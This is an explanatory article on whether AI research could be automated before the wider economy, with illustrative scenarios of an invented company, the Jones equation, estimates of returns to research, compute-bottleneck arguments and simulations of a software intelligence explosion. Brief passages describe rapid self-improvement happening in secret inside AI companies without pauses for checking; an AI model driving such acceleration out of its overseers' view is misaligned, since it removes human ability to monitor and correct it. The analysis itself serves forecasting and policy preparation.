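# Automating AI research before the wider economy: how fast AI capabilities would grow and spread

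## What does it mean for AI research to be automated first?

Automating AI research means using AI systems instead of people to develop AI. This work includes writing code, running experiments, analysing results and choosing which ideas to pursue, and the leading AI companies have already automated part of it. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents (systems that take long chains of actions on a computer) now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to follow up.

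In the research-first order, AI systems take over AI research inside AI companies well before they take over most other work. In the economy-first order, they take over a large share of ordinary work while AI research still depends on people. An AI company can use its product to improve that product before anyone else has it. If this work became largely automatic and went on inside a few companies for months before they released the resulting systems, capabilities could jump before the economy or the public felt any change. How much warning outsiders would get therefore depends largely on which order comes about.

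### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026, most frontier models are large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers trained first to predict text and then to complete tasks.

AI research begins when someone proposes a change, such as a new network design, a new mix of training data or a better way of rewarding right answers, and someone decides which proposals to test. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts these choices as the work of research scientists, along with interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing power. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Research engineers then write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, and collect or generate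 data.

Experiments use a lot of computing power, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the other nine tenths as experimental compute, to test ideas.

Ideas that survive go into the main training run, which occupies a large stock of chips and can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Good ideas raise the run's algorithmic efficiency (*A*), which means the developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

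The company then tests how capable and how dangerous the finished model is. Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff start using the model, often before release. Broad deployment follows when the company releases it to firms and the public. Both kinds of deployment use inference compute, which is the compute needed to run a finished model. The last stage is diffusion, in which the technology spreads through firms, public bodies and households until it changes how they work.

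Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models can already do some of the work in this chain. By Anthropic's account, Claude can work out how to solve a vaguely described engineering problem and matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but it remains much weaker at choosing goals. Toner and colleagues rank the work from lowest to highest as engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI systems to do all four kinds of work.

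Automation could remove nearly all the human hours between the idea and the test report and still leave a good deal of waiting. AI systems can watch a training run and repair it when it fails, but the run still occupies the chips for as long as the computation takes. Executives still decide on release, and customers decide on adoption. AI systems may also be able to do the research before they are widely used for it. Cunningham and colleagues separate "automatability", when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost, from actual automation, which slow adoption or regulation may delay.

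### The research-first order, month by month

Larch is an invented company with 2,000 research staff and a fixed stock of chips. All the figures are illustrative, though a three-month training run is realistic.

In month 0 Larch finishes training a model, A. Larch's staff switch to A at once, while customers keep using the previous model. Within weeks the staff find that A chooses experiments about as well as their senior colleagues do. By month 3 Larch has automated its research, with copies of A handling every step from idea to result and the staff reading summaries and approving the big runs.

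The copies take two months to find improvements that double algorithmic efficiency. Larch uses these improvements to train B from month 5 to month 8. B takes over the research as soon as it is ready and doubles efficiency again in one month. Larch then trains C from month 9 to month 12. By then, it can reach a given level of capability with a quarter of the training compute it needed in month 3, without having bought chips or hired anyone. Larch spent six of the nine months between months 3 and 12 waiting for the two training runs to finish.

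Larch releases C in month 15, after testing it. Its staff have watched three models arrive one after another, but the public sees a single very large step. An insurer buys access to C, tries it on claims letters, rewrites its procedures, satisfies its regulator, and finishes reorganising the claims department in month 33. By month 51, AI systems do most office work across Larch's customers.

Toner and colleagues describe the alarming version of this story, in which a huge acceleration happens in secret inside AI companies. Few effects are visible until the new systems start operating outside the companies, when their impact is suddenly very large. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, tells such a story at length.

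The sequence can also break off, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how likely that was. B might need six months for the second doubling, because A had already found the easy improvements. Or A might write all the code but never learn to plan a research programme. People would still have to do the planning, which would become a bottleneck, a task that limits the pace of all the research because no other task can replace it. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which the staff keep discovering new kinds of necessary work that the models cannot yet do, so people stay central even though progress is fast.

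Month 3 is too precise a date. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to be a single recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view.

### The economy-first order

In a different scenario, Larch's model A is good at claims letters, bookkeeping and routine programming, but most of its research ideas fail when Larch tests them at larger scale. Larch releases it in month 2. By month 14, the insurer has reorganised its claims department, thousands of other firms have made similar changes, and Larch's revenue has tripled. Larch spends the money on chips and on records of how people do particular jobs, and uses both to train model B.

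B covers more trades and writes all the code for Larch's researchers, who run more experiments than before but still choose what to try. By month 48, AI systems do most of the office work at Larch's customers. A later model takes over the last research tasks from Larch's staff only in month 54. By then, AI has been changing the public's workplaces for more than three years, and Larch owns many times the chips it started with.

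An economic feedback loop drives this version. According to Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more compute and generates more data, which raise capabilities again. They consider it self-evident that the loop already runs at the scale of one firm's revenue, but they expect the larger loops through the whole economy to be slower than the one inside research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have defended something close to the economy-first order in an essay. Both loops can run at once, and a real company would probably fall somewhere between the two versions of Larch.

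### Telling the gaps apart

People who speak of a "lag" between the laboratory and the world may have any of three gaps in mind. For Larch they come out like this:

| Gap | Research-first Larch | Economy-first Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Between automating AI research and automating most office work | Research leads by 48 months | Office work leads by 6 months |
| Between internal use of A and public access to anything as capable | 15 months | 2 months |
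| Between release and the insurer's reorganisation | 18 months | 12 months |

Whether AI research is automated before other work depends on which tasks AI systems can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value across the economy. The two may improve together. Some participants at a workshop that Toner and colleagues report on thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected little spillover (gains in one field raising capability in another) without costly data collection in each new field.

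A company chooses how long to use a model internally before releasing it, and can end that gap in a day. The gap is easy to mismeasure. Research-first Larch keeps C to itself for only three months, but the public waits fifteen months for a model as good as A, because Larch never releases A or B. A long wait is also weak evidence that AI research was automated before the wider economy. Economy-first Larch might hold back a model that is mediocre at research if it is too good at breaking into computers.

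After an AI system is released, the pace of change depends on people outside the company that built it. Anthropic expects that even fully automated AI development would not immediately change industrial production or markets. Learning what a drug does over decades of use, for example, takes decades, however intelligent the system studying it is. If the insurer's claims department looks the same in month 20, an outsider cannot tell from that alone whether C handles claims badly or the insurer has not finished rewriting its procedures. Fixing poor claims handling would take more data and training, but a delay in rewriting procedures may end without any further progress in AI.

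### From Good's machine to the present definitions

The idea behind automating AI research first is about as old as computing. Chan and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing in 1951, but the classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and people would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that building it would require a better understanding of the human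 brain or of human thought, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

Good held that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run into a bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, later turned Good's argument into a question about growth rates: how much does a system gain by reinvesting its intelligence in itself? Economists have built formal models of the process since 2017.

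In 2025 and 2026, automating AI research went from an idea to a plan. OpenAI announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Anthropic published internal figures on how much of its development work Claude does. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

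The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled definition. Broadly, it means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Anthropic and AISI reserve the term for full automation, where a system develops its successor without people. The broad sense is more suitable because automation can be partial, and readers can assume it unless an author says otherwise.

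"Intelligence explosion" is easier to misunderstand, because two of the main papers of September 2026 define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Suppose that some measure of capabilities doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never exceeds 24 months however many doublings there are, so capabilities would become infinite at 24 months. Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of progress into months or less. If the series stopped after five doublings, the last four would have taken a little over 11 months instead of the four years they would have needed at the original pace. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not the stricter one. The looser definition is more useful for describing real events,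 because capabilities can become infinite only in the equations. In practice, some problems need solving in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast.

Chan and colleagues focus on software intelligence explosions, in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays the same. These improvements can speed up research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories.

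Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. They measure each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if the links together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but the acceleration can also occur without an explosion, as when doubling times shrink only from 12 months to 11 and a half, or when a short spurt soon hits a bottleneck. If a company's doubling times shrink only because it buys more chips every year, the acceleration is not self-sustaining.

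## Would automated AI research keep speeding up?

In the research-first story, Larch's second doubling of algorithmic efficiency took half as long as its first. A real company's second doubling might take longer. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones, which shortens the next doubling. But each doubling also takes more research than the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made.

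Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this race with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. The dividing line is four papers, because two researchers would write them in the same two months.

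### The Jones equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises the level of technology in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, *L* is research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At any higher β, that percentage shrinks as *A* grows unless enough researchers are added.

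Full automation changes what *L* stands for. The number of AI researchers at work is the available compute, *C*, multiplied by efficiency. If better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues make this substitution, as does the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Writing *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

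dA/dt = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = θ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The stock of chips is constant, so *A* is the only quantity on the right-hand side that changes. The growth rate rises with every improvement if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates only if *r*, which is λ divided by β, exceeds 1. This *r* is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 1.5, doubling all the research ever done makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce grows by a larger factor than the cumulative research that produced the improvement.

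If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then *r* = 1.5. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two months. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, then *r* = 0.8. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so the next takes about 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling again takes six months, the tenth takes about eleven. Progress slows in this second case, but the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient over the ten doublings.

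The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but in the two cases above his *r* is 1.2 and 0.9, compared with ratios of 1.5 and 0.8.

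Ord also questions the form of the equation. When the exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt exceeds 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. But if dA/dt equalled *A* times its logarithm, progress would accelerate for ever without *A* reaching infinity at any date. The infinity therefore depends on economists' choice to use a power of *A*, which they made largely for convenience. Whether progress speeds up at all depends less on that choice.

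### Estimates of *r*

No one has observed fully automated AI research, so the estimates of *r* come from human research. They use the Jones equation, which implies that if efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, the growing number of researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

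Eth and Davidson make a rough version of this calculation for computer algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the typical algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, but Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this figure much because neither jobs nor degrees are a good measure of how many people work on improving algorithms.

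In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho developed a more careful statistical method at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Forethought's report lists Epoch's central estimates of *r* for five fields: 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4.

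Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues rely on these and report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. All three central values are above 1, which suggests acceleration, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

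These figures use a crude measure of research effort, Ho and Whitfill's count of the people who had published papers in each field. If the most useful ideas came from neighbouring fields, the count misses the people who had them. That would bias *r* if those fields grew at a different rate from the field itself.

The separate exponents look less plausible than their ratio, *r*. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. That is hard to believe, since researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and most versions of the Jones model rule it out. Chan and colleagues use the two averages to calculate that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, each would take 82 percent as long, a noticeably gentler acceleration.

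The estimates of *r* may also be inaccurate. The data come from years when AI companies were adding compute very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. That would make *r* too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools for the model to use. Counting these would raise *r*.

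Eth and Davidson try to correct for both. They allow up to a doubling of *r* for improvements outside the main training run and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. These corrections are educated guesses, and the final range is consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

### More researchers or better ones

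Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* treats research labour as a head count. Ord notes that the equation therefore describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its research to make AI researchers more intelligent.

But the head count can also overstate AI's contribution. The substitution is exact only if *A* measures inference efficiency, the amount of work a model does with a given amount of compute. Existing estimates of *r* for AI use training efficiency instead, and better training gives a company a more capable model, not more copies of the old one. To use the same equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

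Running more copies of today's AI systems helps only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly, and people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, but in that run more AI labour soon stopped being a substitute for better AI labour.

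*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from this problem. The standard equation implies that enough first-year students could always match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates the efficiency of automated researchers from their capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

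In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. This can happen even if AI systems never take over the last human task, provided that the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. He estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52).

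When Tadepalli ran simulations across these uncertainties, acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of them. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten. The 49 percent also leaves out experimental compute, so it assumes that a shortage of experiments does not prevent acceleration.

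### The compute objection

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and they need chips to do so. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the new researchers may have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, clever planning can make up for missing experiments almost without limit. Below 1, each input is worth little without the other, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling. The usual formula for total research input *F*, with equal weights on experimental compute *E* and labour *L*, is:

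F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If labour and compute both equal 1 today, *F* is also 1. With σ = 0.7, ρ is −0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows without limit. If compute stays at 1, *F* then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2^2.33, or about 5. An unlimited number of AI researchers would therefore raise total research input only about fivefold.

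The table shows how many times larger total research input becomes as labour grows, for three values of σ.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | No limit |

A ceiling on research input eventually stops the acceleration even if *r* is well above 1. Once *F* stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency depends only on how hard ideas are to find, as it would with a fixed human staff. At β = 0.4, each further doubling would take 1.3 times as long as the last. The objection is hard to test early because the values in the table's three columns are close at ten times today's labour and separate only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

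The 0.7 figure comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI applied it to AI research to argue that acceleration from software alone would soon fade. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's reply to this argument, objects that factories are a poor guide. The manufacturing data cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten implausible in itself, because a company with unlimited expert labour could design each experiment better, stop failing ones early and improve every piece of its code. He thinks the most likely values lie between those in the second and third columns of the table.

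### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI itself. They first worked out what acceleration requires at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With a weight of one third, *r* would have to exceed 3, well above all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, acceleration without limit requires ideas to become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

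The estimate of σ uses data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. On this measure, σ was 2.58, well above 1.

They then repeated the estimate, this time assuming that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the largest current training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, σ was about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

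Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to distinguish from it. They had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute for every company and year. OpenAI's nine-to-one split in favour of experiments in 2024 suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

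The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. There is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If small experiments are good enough, every gain in efficiency reduces the compute they need, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. Davidson adds that large experiments cannot have been essential in the past. Over ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell, yet progress in algorithms did not slow.

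The history of those algorithms weakens his last point. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested increased training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. Even with generous allowances for those they could not test, the total factor stayed below 100.

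Most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. The biggest single step was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, and the advantage was still growing. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute and could account for a gain of about 3,400 times. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale.

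If this is right, researchers made much of their past progress in algorithms only because compute kept growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would make less progress, and its true *r* would be lower than the historical figure. The steady progress that Davidson cites could have come from larger training runs making existing ideas more valuable, even as large experiments became scarcer. Small tests might also miss the next idea as important as the transformer, since an idea that matters greatly at large scale can look unremarkable at small scale.

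However, this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because companies were looking for ideas that would work on ever larger runs. A company that could not buy more chips would have a strong reason to look for ideas that work without them, and might find some. We can't tell from history whether it would, because no leading AI company has yet had to go long without more chips.

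In the second Forethought paper, Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block the acceleration early on but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. A much smaller acceleration would still count as self-sustaining while it lasted.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

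The estimates of *r* mostly concern a future in which people no longer take part in research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop already sustains itself with the present mix of people and AI. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

They begin with the return to research, which is again the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency and research inputs to have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1.

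They then measure the capability gained from better algorithms with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

The remaining number, the gain in research productivity from each point on the index, is the least known of the three, so they calculate how large it would have to be for research to keep speeding up. The product 1 × 6.5 × this number must exceed 1, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. At that rate, one doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research productivity, and the extra research is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

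To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). At this rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research productivity by about 1.5. The required factor is 2, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

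Even the 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. People's work is also only one input to research, so making staff four times as productive increases total research effort less than fourfold.

But an average can hide a rising trend. If AI had raised productivity by only 25 percent over the first 8 of the 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain had come over the last 8, the recent gain would be about 16 percent per point, roughly at the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but the gains probably did grow over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan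 and colleagues judge that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent. The calculation leaves out the money that better models earn and that companies spend on more chips. It also uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and other estimates differ enough to change the answer on their own. An estimate from February 2026, which counts every kind of software improvement, is a tenfold gain per year. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would then be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests a gain of only 1.5 times per year for small training runs, which would raise the threshold to about 42 percent.

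## How long could the research phase last, and how far could it get?

If an AI company fully automates its research, whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on *r* and on how much compute the experiments need. The size of the lead the company could build also depends on how fast the automated research runs at the start, how long each round of improvement takes, and how much the software can still improve.

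### A simulation of full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates the period after full automation, which begins when the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore grows 900-fold. For a company of Larch's size, with 2,000 research staff, that is equivalent to 1.8 million people. Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce of 2 million to 200 million by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates while doing a day's research. Their estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

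In the simulation, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses the research to check it. Davidson and Houlden draw four numbers at random for each run:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the moment of full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |
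| How many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each doubling of software then takes 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. At the medians, this factor is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling therefore takes about eleven days, and the second is only 3 percent shorter. The value of *r* falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so progress eventually slows in every run.

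Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They credit half of recent progress to growing compute, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. In 57 percent of the runs, the company makes at least three years of overall progress in one year, and in 18 percent it makes at least ten. The chances of making the same amounts of progress in four months are 41 and 12 percent. They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously.

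The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at an average of six times its old pace, and the simulation draws an initial speed-up above six 60 percent of the time. Fitting ten years into one requires an average of twenty times the old pace, and 17 percent of the draws are above twenty. A company whose research jumped to a new speed and stayed there would therefore have almost the same chances as in the full simulation. The feedback loop matters more over four months, where a constant speed would give a 21 percent chance of three years of progress and a zero percent chance of ten, compared with 41 and 12 percent in the full simulation.

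The range for the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. They estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress as a whole 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, came to a total of 28 for software. A simple formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

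Both the formula and the simulation set σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, to 1, so a shortage of experiments never caps research. At 0.7, the figure from American manufacturing, research input could rise at most fivefold, which would make a speed-up of 8 impossible.

### The room left for improvement

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative of the four numbers. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, which would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six factors of ten.

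They then add four to ten factors of ten for improvements on human learning, bringing the total to six to sixteen. They see room for improvement because people live too briefly to see much data, spend little of that time studying anything relevant to AI research, and have brains limited by biology. Effective compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress at that rate.

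Gains on this scale have no precedent. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. They report that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software-driven acceleration would last beyond a factor of ten, or about one year of progress. Ord lists several points where progress could stall well short of the limits of intelligence, such as the best that a neural network can do on silicon chips, or a lack of training data in some fields.

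Even three years of progress would be a large step. It took about three years to go from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Davidson and Houlden expect that if a company started with AI systems as good as top human researchers, another step of that size would give it systems well beyond human ability in many fields.

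Other forecasts have varied widely. Davidson and Houlden note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible in 2014 that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model covered more of the economy, including growing spending on chips, hardware research and partial automation. The 2025 simulation leaves these out to study software more closely. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden bring back partial automation and let the speed-up build over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one then rises to 32 percent, probably because they also chose more favourable values for *r* and for the distance to the limits.

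### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate a different path, which starts at today's pace and accelerates much more sharply. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and that each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The pace has then risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the time:

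4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

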